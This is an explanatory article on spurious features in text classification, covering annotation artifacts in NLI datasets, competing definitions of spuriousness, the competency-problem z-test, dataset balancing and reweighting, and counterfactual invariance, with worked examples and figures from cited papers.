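# Harmful and legitimate predictive features in text classification

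## Text classifiers and what gets called a spurious feature

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. Examples include spam filters, software that sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and software that flags abusive comments for a moderator. Developers rarely write the sorting rules themselves. They gather correctly labelled texts, and a learning algorithm searches them for properties that go with each label. Any such property is called a feature. It can be a word, a phrase, a score written in digits, the length of the text, or the number of words that two sentences share.

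Some correlations between words and labels exist because of what the words mean. "Wonderful" is associated with favourable reviews because people use it to praise things. Others come from how someone collected the texts, and quite a few have both origins. Researchers call a correlation, and the feature behind it, spurious when they think a classifier should not rely on the correlation. They disagree about what makes a correlation unfit to rely on, so some ordinary words count as flaws in the data by one standard and as legitimate evidence by another.

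The problem is easiest to see in an old, simple classifier, logistic regression over a bag of words. It ignores word order and counts how often each word occurs, multiplies each count by a weight learned from the training examples, adds the products to get a sum s, and converts s to a probability of the positive label using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A word with a large positive weight therefore raises that probability. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted such a classifier to sentences from film reviews. The words with the largest positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Those with the largest negative weights included "boring" and "failure", but also "seagal", the name of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, which had a larger negative weight than "failure". Neural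 networks learn from the same correlations, although they do not keep one fixed weight per word.

Relying on "spielberg" does no visible harm while new reviews resemble the old ones, and it may even help. Standard testing will not reveal this reliance either, because developers hold back some of the collected texts as a test set, which contains the same correlations as the rest. The reliance becomes a problem when there is a change of distribution, meaning that the texts the classifier is used on differ systematically from the ones it was trained on. Wang and Culotta imagine Spielberg making a bad film. Its reviews contain his name, so the classifier may call them favourable.

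A classifier can mislabel individual texts even without any such change. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes reviews in which "film" correlated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. The classifier had learned a weight of −0.236 for "movie" and only a small positive weight for "good", so it labelled "Really good movie" as negative.

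### Three tasks and four examples

Most of the research on spurious features in text concerns three tasks. One is sentiment classification, in which the label marks a text as favourable or unfavourable. Wang and Culotta used 10,662 sentences from film reviews and 20,232 sentences from reviews in Amazon's Kindle store. Each Kindle sentence was labelled by the star rating of its review, with four or five stars counting as positive and one or two as negative. The researchers checked 500 of these labels by hand and found 484 correct.

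In toxicity classification, a comment is labeled toxic if it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained their classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not.

Natural language inference, the least familiar of the three, takes a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. The pair is an entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, a contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be either. The two best-known datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs from more varied sources. For SNLI, paid crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise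 and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's entailed hypothesis was that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one was that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family. The contradiction was that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

Four features from these tasks will serve as test cases for every definition:

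- the name "Spielberg" in a film review, which goes with the positive label;
- the word "not" in a hypothesis, which goes with contradiction;
- the string "8/10" in a review, which goes with the positive label;
- an identity word such as "gay" in an online comment, which goes with the toxic label.

Dixon and colleagues found the identity word "gay" in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In their test sample 9.6% of comments were toxic, and if that rate holds for the whole collection, somewhat more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Early versions of their classifier accordingly gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The pattern does not hold for every identity word, since "atheist" appeared in 0.09% of toxic comments and 0.10% of comments overall. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of a link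 between an identity word and toxicity: the make-up of the forum's users, the labellers' prejudices, and how comments were chosen for labelling.

### The hypothesis-only experiments of 2018

The word "not" is on the list because of two papers from 2018. A hypothesis by itself does not entail or contradict anything, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right about a third of the time on a three-label dataset.

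Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave only the hypotheses to fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against 35.4% and 35.2%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test with a neural network on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline by a significant margin on six of them. The network scored 69.00% on SNLI, against 34.28%, and about 55% on MultiNLI, against about 35%.

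The explanation is that people take shortcuts when they have to write hypotheses quickly. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and the next easiest is to say that everyone in the picture is asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. Workers writing a neutral hypothesis tended to add a purpose, perhaps because an example in SNLI's instructions turned two running dogs into puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artifacts.

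Classifiers that saw both the premise and the hypothesis also benefited from the artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of the three systems they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may arise because pairs without tell-tale words can also be difficult for other reasons, but a drop of about twenty points is hard to explain that way alone.

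The artifacts lie in the mixture of examples. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, no single example is wrong. "Not taking money" does contradict a caption about a woman selling sticks, and "not" is the word that makes it do so. Some of the hypothesis-only success did not come from artifacts. On one dataset, Poliak and colleagues found that the network correctly predicted that "experts" in a sentence were sentient and that a "campaign" was not. They put this in a separate category because knowing what campaigns are is part of understanding language, even if the network makes the prediction without using the premise.

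### Confounders, interventions and counterfactuals

Researchers borrow three terms from the study of cause and effect to describe more exactly how "not" differs from "Spielberg". One short review, labeled positive, is enough to explain all three: "Spielberg's new film is brilliant. 8/10."

An intervention deliberately changes one thing and keeps everything else the same, such as replacing only the word "Spielberg" with "Kevin". A counterfactual states what the label would have been if the name had been different. Here, it would still have been positive. Replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful" would probably change the label, although the 8/10 rating would then seem inconsistent with the wording.

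If Spielberg's name makes no difference to a review's label, their correlation across thousands of reviews must come from a confounder, a common cause of both. Here the confounder is the film, which determines whether Spielberg's name comes up and also affects whether the review is favourable. The way people collect data can also create such a correlation. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, mention search engines that return favourable reviews for famous films, so that a title like "Titanic" becomes correlated with praise.

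*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) defines a spurious correlation by two conditions. Some factor must carry information about both the text and the label in the training data, and that factor's link with the label need not hold elsewhere. The paper's example is a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patient records. Hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how they format records, so the classifier learns to rely on formatting marks, which are useless at a new hospital. A correlation is not spurious merely because its strength varies. "Boring" may count more against a book than against a toaster, but the paper does not call it spurious, because the word has a direct causal link to the label in both cases.

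The "8/10" at the end of the review is harder, because the counterfactual depends on where the label comes from. If the label is the number of stars the reviewer clicked on the website, as in the Kindle data, then the reviewer's opinion produced both the stars and the digits, and editing the digits to "2/10" afterwards doesn't change the stars. If the label is a reader's judgement of the text, the same edit might well change it. Feder and colleagues draw a similar distinction in general terms. A doctor's diagnosis shapes the clinical note written after it, whereas a moderator's judgement of a comment results from the comment.

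Leaving everything else alone can also be difficult in practice. Nobody observes both versions of the same event, which is why medicine needs trials. With texts, one can write the second version and ask someone to label it. Changing a director's name this way works well. Feder and colleagues ask readers to try turning a review of a book into a review of a restaurant with all else equal, and it is not clear what would count as success.

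### Three definitions

In statistics, a correlation between two things is "spurious" when neither causes the other. Researchers who work on text often use the word differently, and Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) sort their usage into three definitions in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*.

They call the first *ingenuine*, meaning that the correlation has no apparent reason. Their examples are "cat" and "sleeping", which correlate with the contradiction label in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues do offer a possible reason for "cat". They suspect that the photo collection was full of dogs, so mentioning a cat was an easy way to contradict a caption. But that reason concerns how people wrote the dataset and doesn't help a classifier learn inference.

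Schwartz and Stanovsky object that this definition is subjective, and they give "not" as a word on which people could differ. The objection is more serious for some words than for others. Wang and Culotta used a definition of this kind, asking whether one would expect a word, all else being equal, to be a determining factor in the label. Their two annotators agreed on 96% of the words they judged. But those words came from sentiment and toxicity data, where most cases are as clear as "Spielberg" or "masterpiece", so the figure is weak evidence of how well people would agree on negation in inference.

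Under the second definition, a spurious feature is *ungeneralizable*, meaning that its correlation with the label holds for particular examples but not in general. The reason for the correlation no longer matters, so even a meaningful word can be spurious. "Amazing" expresses praise, but a classifier that relies on it will misclassify "not amazing" and most sarcasm. The threshold is still subjective, because nearly every feature fails somewhere and someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable.

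The third definition, *every-word*, has no threshold. It treats any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, so "amazing" is as spurious as "Spielberg". Schwartz and Stanovsky take it from Gardner and colleagues (2021), whose ideal task, a competency problem, is one in which no single feature gives any information about the label.

So "Spielberg" is spurious under all three definitions, if one grants that directors make bad films, while "not" is certainly spurious only under the third. Joshi and colleagues think that calling both features "spurious" obscures the difference between two problems. They call "Spielberg" irrelevant and "not" necessary, and distinguish them by estimating the probability that removing or adding the feature would change the correct label.

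### Four frames in 287 papers

Schwartz and Stanovsky sorted definitions. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted reasons. They searched an academic database for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, discarded the irrelevant and low-quality ones, and read what was left for the grounds on which each paper objected to a correlation. The final sample was 287 papers, and four grounds, or "frames", covered nearly all of it:

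| Frame | What a model should use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Correlations that are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |

A paper could use several frames at once, so the shares overlap. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition of "spurious" from statistics. The sample includes a lot of image research, so the shares describe machine learning as a whole and might differ for text alone.

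Applying any of the frames requires a further decision. Relevance requires a description of the task. Generalizability requires a list of the settings that matter, because one can imagine a setting in which any given correlation breaks, and Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely supply this list. Human-likeness requires an account of how people do the task, and harmfulness an account of what counts as harm. From this they conclude that spuriousness mostly depends on what the developer expects and is only rarely a property of the data. That seems a little too strong. Once someone has specified the task and the source of the label, one can determine whether swapping "Spielberg" for "Kevin" changes the label. But they are right that the task can't be determined from the data, and the four test cases show how much depends on the choice of task.

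| | Relevance | Generalizability | Human-likeness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in a film review | Spurious | Sound until he makes a bad film | Spurious | No objection |
| "not" in a hypothesis | Sound | Spurious outside crowdsourced data | Sound, if read with the premise | No objection |
| "8/10" in a review | Depends on the task | Sound where reviewers score out of ten | Sound | No objection |
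| Identity word in a comment | Spurious | Sound | Spurious | Spurious |

"Spielberg" counts as a spurious feature, as most people would expect, but generalizability, the most common frame, gives the weakest reason for calling it one. His films may keep getting good reviews for years, and as long as they do, the correlation will hold on new data.

In the case of "not", the frames apply to slightly different things, the word itself and the habit of predicting contradiction whenever it appears, so one can object to the habit and still want the classifier to use the word. The word is clearly relevant to whether two sentences contradict each other, and any human reader would use it, but only together with the premise. The habit, which Gururangan and colleagues exposed, ignores the premise. It also fails on generalizability, since Feder and colleagues note that the correlation appears in crowdsourced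 data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

A score of "8/10" in a film review meets nearly every criterion for a legitimate feature, and a person in a hurry would look at it first. Its relevance, however, depends on the task. If the task is to find out whether the reviewer liked the film, the score is about the best evidence in the text. If the task is to tell whether the prose is favourable, perhaps because the classifier will later have to read reviews without scores, the score lets the classifier predict the label without assessing the prose.

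The generalizability and harmfulness frames conflict directly over the identity word. Bell and Wang accept that the correlation between mentions of minority groups and toxicity is real and stable, because these groups are frequent targets of abuse. A developer who cares only about generalizability therefore has no reason to object to it, and the classifier may well score higher on held-out comments from the same forum if it uses the word. Under the harmfulness frame, the same correlation is among the clearest cases of a spurious one, because relying on it harms people who mention the group without abusing anyone, such as someone who writes "I am a gay man".

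## The claim that every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue for the every-word definition of a spurious feature roughly as follows:

1. Context can reverse what any word contributes to a text, as "not" or sarcasm does with "amazing".
2. The meaning of a text therefore lies in how its words combine, and one word alone says little about the meaning of the whole.
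3. A classifier that predicts a label from one word has therefore learned something other than how language works, such as a habit of the people who wrote the texts.
4. A dataset meant to test or teach understanding should give such a classifier nothing to find. Among the texts that contain any given word, every label should be equally common.

A task that meets the last condition is called a "competency problem", after the linguists' term for a speaker's ability to understand nearly any well-formed sentence of their own language. The condition is p(y | x_i) = 1/2 for every word i when there are two labels, and 1/3 when there are three, where y is the label and x_i is 1 if the text contains word i.

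Few people would dispute the first two steps, but the last one is a much stronger claim than they support. Negation and sarcasm allow "amazing" to appear in hostile reviews, but they don't make it likely to appear there exactly as often as in friendly ones, which the condition requires. Gardner and colleagues grant that in a random sample of real reviews the word would go with praise. They attribute this to how people choose words when they review films, which they regard as separate from understanding English. They therefore impose uniformity as a condition on a dataset built for a particular purpose, and don't claim that ordinary text meets it.

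The claim depends heavily on the classifier's purpose. Relying on "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews accurately, they say, but misleading if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment, because a classifier can score well by using the word without understanding anything. A developer who only wants reviews sorted could accept the whole argument and keep "amazing" in the classifier. The slogan that all simple correlations are spurious sounds broader because it leaves out the purpose, and some of the later disagreement comes from reading it that way.

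All four test cases are spurious under this definition, which is demanding. In a competency dataset of film reviews, for example, half of the reviews containing "8/10" would have to be negative. One can write such reviews ("My brother gave this 8/10, but I hated it"), and they would be a good test of reading comprehension, but the dataset would not resemble the reviews on any real site.

Requiring p(y | x_i) to be uniform also gives the wrong result when the labels are not equally common. In Dixon and colleagues' data, somewhat more than half of the comments containing the identity word "gay" were toxic, which is close to the 50% required for a uniform distribution. Comments containing a word unrelated to toxicity, such as "Tuesday", would be toxic about 9.6% of the time, the same rate as comments in general. Taken literally, the definition would therefore count "Tuesday" as spuriously correlated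 with the label, while "gay" would nearly pass as uncorrelated. The definition can be fixed by requiring instead that the word not change the probability of the label, so that p(y | x_i) = p(y). Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that this change leaves the original claims intact. The two versions are nearly equivalent for SNLI, whose three labels are about equally common.

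### How a habit becomes a correlation

Someone who tries to build a competency problem will probably fail, because the people who collect or write the texts have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as a collector drawing examples from an ideal pool in which every word is balanced. When an example contains a certain word and has label 0, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. Every other example goes into the dataset. If the word is "amazing" and label 0 means negative, r is the chance that the collector rejects a negative review because it contains "amazing". They offer this as an approximation of what biased collection produces and don't claim that people think this way.

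Suppose that the collector's draws include 100 examples of each label that contain the word. All 100 with label 1 go into the dataset, and on average so do 100(1 − r) of those with label 0. The share of label 1 among the examples that contain the word is then

p = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

If the collector rejects no examples with label 0 (r = 0), the share p of examples with label 1 is 1/2, and it rises to 1 as r rises to 1. If the collector rejects one in five (r = 0.2), 100 examples with label 1 and 80 with label 0 remain, so p is about 0.556.

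Collecting more data in the same way reduces the random scatter around 0.556 but does not bring that value closer to 0.5. The scatter has the usual binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of occurrences of the word. Substituting p = 1/(2 − r) gives (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). The paper squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which looks like a mistake because at r = 0 it would give 1/(16n), while the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n). The statistical test that follows does not use this expression.

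The test compares the observed share p̂ with the share p0 that one would expect from unbiased collection:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

The result, z, is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds the expected one. With two labels it simplifies to z = 2√n(p̂ − 0.5). At r = 0.2, a word with 100 occurrences has an expected z of 1.1, which could easily arise by chance. A word with 2,025 occurrences has an expected z of 5, which is roughly the threshold for counting as an artifact. Testing some 28,000 words at once makes false positives likely, so Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000.

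| Occurrences of the word | Smallest share that reaches z = 5 | Rejection rate r that produces this share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2,025 | 0.556 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5025 | 0.01 |

With a million occurrences of a word, the test detects a collector who discards one example in a hundred, which is why Gardner and colleagues expect larger datasets to contain more artifacts. A high z means we can be confident that a word is out of balance, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes a classifier would make by using the word. A tiny imbalance in a very common word can score higher than a severe one in a rare word.

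Employing more writers reduces the effect of some habits. If one writer overuses "cat" in contradictions and another overuses it in entailments, the two habits partly cancel out. Shared habits do not cancel out, and writers who read the same instructions are likely to share a few.

### What the test finds in SNLI

Earlier researchers usually looked for artifacts with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p̂(y | x_i)/p̂(y). When the labels are equally common, this ranks words by p̂(y | x_i) alone. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, therefore ranks highest, so researchers had to set a minimum count by hand, whereas the z-test accounts for how often a word occurs.

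Some words score high on both the z-test and mutual information. In SNLI's training set, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 contradictions containing "nobody" and 13 examples containing it under the other two labels. With p0 = 1/3, that gives a z of about 68. The z-test also picks out many common words with small imbalances, which a ranking by mutual information would miss. The two highest-scoring words for the neutral label are "for" and "to", perhaps because workers wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, and the highest-scoring word for entailment is "there".

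Gardner and colleagues also ran the test on a parsing problem, deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" in "ate spaghetti with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun. The features were verb-preposition pairs. Gardner and colleagues do not count pairs that lean heavily towards one answer as artifacts, because English nearly fixes the answer. For example, a phrase beginning with "of" hardly ever attaches to "have". The exemption is sensible, but it rests on knowledge of English, since a rule of grammar and a writer's habit can produce the same z-score. Someone who thinks that "amazing" is legitimate evidence of praise could argue for the same exemption.

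An imbalance in the data matters more if classifiers learn it. Gardner and colleagues tested this with ALBERT-base, a small neural network trained first on ordinary text and then on SNLI. For each label, they chose 50 words with high z-scores and 50 with low ones. They gave the network each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round, and averaged the probability it assigned to the label. The average was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, a similar network showed a difference of 2.2 points for entailment.

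The paper acknowledges that one-word inputs are odd and that the results may not reflect how the network treats the same words in context. It uses them because swapping words inside real sentences mostly produces nonsense. The caveat deserves some weight, because a network given only "nobody" must still assign some probability to each label, and contradiction is a good guess given how often the word appears with that label in SNLI. The experiment shows that the network learned these frequencies, but not that they would override the content of two complete sentences.

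Serrano and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they used ordinary test examples. They took about 50 of the words most strongly correlated with each label and divided the test examples containing them into those with the word's usual label and those with an unusual one. A network that has not learned the correlation should be equally accurate on both groups. Three copies of a larger network, RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, were more accurate on the examples with usual labels, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was at most about 2 in 10^23. The words may not account for the whole gap, because the examples with unusual labels may also be harder for other reasons or more often mislabelled.

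### Editing examples to remove the correlations

One popular remedy is to take existing texts, change a few words in each, and have someone label the results. Gardner and colleagues work out when the edited texts will be balanced. For a given word, let s be the probability that the edit changed the label, among edited texts that contain the word. Let e be the probability that the edit put the word there. If edits treat all words independently, which is a strong assumption, the share of label 1 among edited texts with the word is

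(1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r).

This equals 1/2 in only three cases. One is r = 0, when the original data had no bias to repair. Another is e = 1, which would require editors to insert every missing word into every text. The practical one is s = 1/2, where edits change the label half the time.

The collector with r = 0.2 shows why. Suppose the edits leave the word in place and change something around it (e = 0). If the label never changes, the share stays at 0.556. If it always changes, the share becomes 0.444, so the word is now correlated with the other label by the same amount. If it changes in half of the edits, the share becomes 0.5.

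Real editors do not treat words independently. An editor who wants to make a favourable review unfavourable, for example, first changes a word like "amazing". Gardner and colleagues therefore present the result as guidance for people who manage editing projects. They suggest aiming for label changes in about half of the edits, trying not to let the changes depend on which words are edited, and continuing to check the z-scores.

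They then looked at edited versions of two datasets. BoolQ consists of paragraphs with yes-or-no questions, and the editors had rewritten the questions. The median s across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were correlated with one answer, but in the edited questions nearly all of them fell within the range expected by chance. For IMDb, a collection of film reviews, s was 1 for every word because every edit reversed the sentiment. The edited reviews showed no apparent improvement over the originals.

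Both outcomes fit the advice to change half of the labels, but the IMDb result does not fit the formula behind it. If edits always changed the label and left the words unchanged, "amazing" should have ended up leaning negative. Editors probably prevented this by replacing "amazing" with a word like "awful" when they reversed a review, so each word entered the edited set with its usual label. The proof assumes that there is no such dependence. The two datasets also differ in their task, so comparing them is a weak test in any case.

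### Balancing too little and balancing too much

The argument that context can reverse any word does not obviously stop at words. Schwartz and Stanovsky use a tiny sentiment dataset to show what happens if one balances only single words:

| Split | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
| Training | not bad | positive |
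| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label in the training set, so this is a competency problem. A classifier could get all four training examples right by learning what the words mean and how "not" works, or by memorising the four word pairs. A classifier that memorises the pairs will call "not very good" positive, because the text contains "very good", and can only guess about "good", which matches none of the pairs.

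"Very good" therefore has the same defect as "good", because it predicts the label in training but context can reverse its meaning. If that makes a correlation spurious, one has to balance word pairs as well. The same reasoning applies to longer phrases, such as "worst day ever", and to any way of interpreting text that fails when the writer is sarcastic.

Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the consequence with the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The left half of the table contains the original training set, and the right half contains the examples one would add to balance the pairs.

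| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

In the original set, neither digit alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. After the additions, every pair of digits occurs with both labels, so a classifier that looks only at the digits can't learn anything. The table alone does not quite prove that all the information is gone, because a classifier that treats the asterisk as a third symbol can still learn to reverse its answer whenever the asterisk appears. Balancing the pairs has only moved the information into triples. The general argument deals with this by balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text in the dataset. Complete texts then occur equally often with every label, and no method can learn anything from them.

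Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing in between would remove all spurious correlations and still leave something to learn, and whether any procedure would find it. They think that adversarial filtering, a common procedure, moves toward the extreme where nothing is left to learn. It discards the examples that a trained model classifies easily, and a stronger model classifies more of them easily by using subtler combinations of features. They also doubt that the middle level is desirable, since readers need default assumptions when a text leaves things out.

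### The remedy and the definition

This is a convincing objection to balancing as a complete cure, and a later experiment found the same problem in real data. Serrano and colleagues weighted training examples to bring thousands of words at once (3,866 in SNLI) closer to an even split between labels. They then checked 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, which they had not adjusted for. The table shows the average gap between the label shares for a word or pair and the label shares in the whole dataset. QNLI is another inference dataset, and QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates.

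| Dataset | Single words, before and after | Word pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057, 0.040 | 0.059, 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042, 0.012 | 0.134, 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154, 0.047 | 0.215, 0.224 |

In all three datasets, the words became more balanced but the pairs became less balanced. On a fourth dataset, MultiNLI, the method failed even for single words, which already had little imbalance. RoBERTa-large still favoured the usual labels after training on the reweighted SNLI, though the evidence for this was weaker than before.

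The word "nobody" shows why reweighting is so hard. It goes with contradiction in 2,368 examples and with other labels in only 13. To even out the labels, those 13 would need twice the total weight of the 2,368, or about 364 times as much weight each. The network would still train on only 13 such examples, and Serrano and colleagues suspect that examples with unusual labels are sometimes of lower quality. Reweighting did reduce the imbalance between words, but on SNLI it removed only about 30% of it, so some surviving bias is no surprise. On QNLI it removed about 70%, and for a network trained from scratch the probability of the remaining bias arising by chance rose from 3 in 10^61 to about 2 in 10^10, which is much weaker but still strong evidence of bias.

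Writing new examples avoids some of these limits. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, had a language model write new sentence pairs and kept only those with none of the features that had the highest z-scores at that point. These features included single words, word pairs, the length of the hypothesis and the overlap between the sentences. The language model had learned SNLI's correlations too, so at first the filter would have thrown out about 85% of the pairs it wrote in the style of SNLI. The researchers therefore trained the model to avoid those correlations.

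They then trained the same classifier on the original SNLI and on a filtered and extended version. On the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, accuracy rose from 80.34% to 82.82%. On the full test set it fell from 90.45% to 88.08%, as expected if the classifier relied less on correlations that the test set shares. Training on a version of MultiNLI modified in the same way raised accuracy on HANS, a test set in which shared words often mislead, from 54.36% to 67.69%. Larger networks gained less, between one and two and a half points on average across the test sets. The new SNLI also had 927,906 examples instead of 549,367, so the extra data may account for part of the improvement. Still, partial balancing seems to help, and Schwartz and Stanovsky say in a footnote that it can.

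It is less clear whether their objection also defeats the definition. The two toy datasets do not contradict it. The four sentiment phrases meet the condition and a classifier can learn them properly, and exclusive-or is an almost perfect example of a competency problem. Gardner and colleagues asked for single features to be uninformative, but they expected combinations to carry the meaning and never asked for every combination to be balanced.

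The objection is more serious for the argument behind the definition. If "good" is spurious because context can reverse it, then so is "very good", and so is every phrase short of the whole text. Stopping at single words therefore requires a further reason. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and Eisenstein notes that the choice matters especially in languages that build long words from many parts, where one word can express what takes a phrase in English. One practical reason to start with words is that they are the easiest shortcuts to find and learn, so a dataset that a classifier can solve with single words is a poor test of understanding. That justifies a minimum standard for test sets, but it doesn't show that "amazing" is bad evidence about a review.

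Later writers have mostly kept the test and narrowed the claim. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that words will be perfectly balanced only in very rare circumstances, even if no annotator has any bias, so a high z-score doesn't prove that something went wrong in data collection. Joshi and colleagues object that a classifier's prediction ought to depend on a word like "not", which is compatible with a balanced dataset. In the four training phrases above, "not" by itself doesn't predict the label, yet replacing it with "very" changes the label every time.

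People who look for artifacts in practice also judge for themselves which correlations count as artifacts. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* describes classifiers that predict the answers to language model benchmark questions from only single words and adjacent word pairs.

The 2024 paper cites the z-test among earlier methods, but its own measure is whether such a simple classifier succeeds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks word pairs by a score that gives less weight to frequency, because a standard score had put "in the" at the top. Under the new score, each of the 15 highest-ranked pairs for contradiction appeared with that label more than 85% of the time. The procedure treats very common phrases with slight imbalances as noise, although these are the correlations the z-test detects best.

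Serrano and colleagues, including Dodge and Smith, who had also worked on the 2021 paper, narrow the claim most clearly. They apply it only to natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where they consider it "relatively uncontroversial". They do not include sentiment classification, which supplied the example of "amazing", and there is good reason to treat it differently. In the other two tasks, the label describes a relation between two texts, which should not be predictable from the word "nobody" appearing somewhere in the pair. A sentiment label describes the text itself, and "amazing" is one of the words the writer used to express the sentiment.

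## Correlation with the label and causal effect on the label

Replacing "amazing" with "awful" in a review usually changes the label, while replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" does not. The z-test cannot detect this difference because it uses only how often a word occurs with each label. A label is *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature, with the rest of the text held fixed, would not change the label of any text. Under an alternative definition, a feature is spurious if it correlates with the label but the label is counterfactually invariant to it.

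*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "counterfactual invariance" to describe what a stress test checks, namely whether a classifier's output stays the same when someone alters a part of the text that should not matter.

The definition applies to each text individually, because labels can change while their average stays the same. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a model in which an intervention reverses every outcome without affecting the overall distribution. If half of a set of reviews are favourable, an edit that reversed every label would still leave half of them favourable.

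The uniform-distribution criterion needs only labelled data, but counterfactual invariance also needs a causal model of what produces the words and the label, because data rarely include both the original and counterfactual versions of a text.

### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein compares the two criteria using a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Each review consists of a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The verb and the adjective determine whether the label is positive or negative, and the dish has no effect on it.

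The grammar generates the dish and the sentiment together, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls how closely they are linked. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.5, 200 reviews include on average 75 that praise pizza and 25 that criticise it, so 75% of the pizza reviews are positive. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review never changes its label.

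Next, the grammar generates the wording. A positive review contains "was delicious" with probability β+ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative review contains "was disappointing" with probability β− and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. The table shows the average counts in 200 reviews, half of them positive, for two settings of β+ and β−.

| Wording | Label | β+ = 0.9, β− = 0.7 | β+ = β− = 0.5 |
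|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 90 | 50 |
| wasn't disappointing | positive | 10 | 50 |
| was disappointing | negative | 70 | 50 |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 30 | 50 |

When β+ = 0.9 and β− = 0.7, 25% of the reviews with a negated verb are positive (10 of 40), as are 75% of the reviews containing "delicious" (90 of 120). When both probabilities are 0.5, both shares are 50%, so neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the label, but editing either one still reverses the label of every review.

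The grammar therefore proves two things:

- Counterfactual invariance does not imply that a feature is uninformative. The label is invariant to "pizza", but "pizza" predicts it.
- An uninformative feature need not be one to which the label is invariant. With both probabilities at 0.5, "delicious" predicts nothing, but changing it changes the label.

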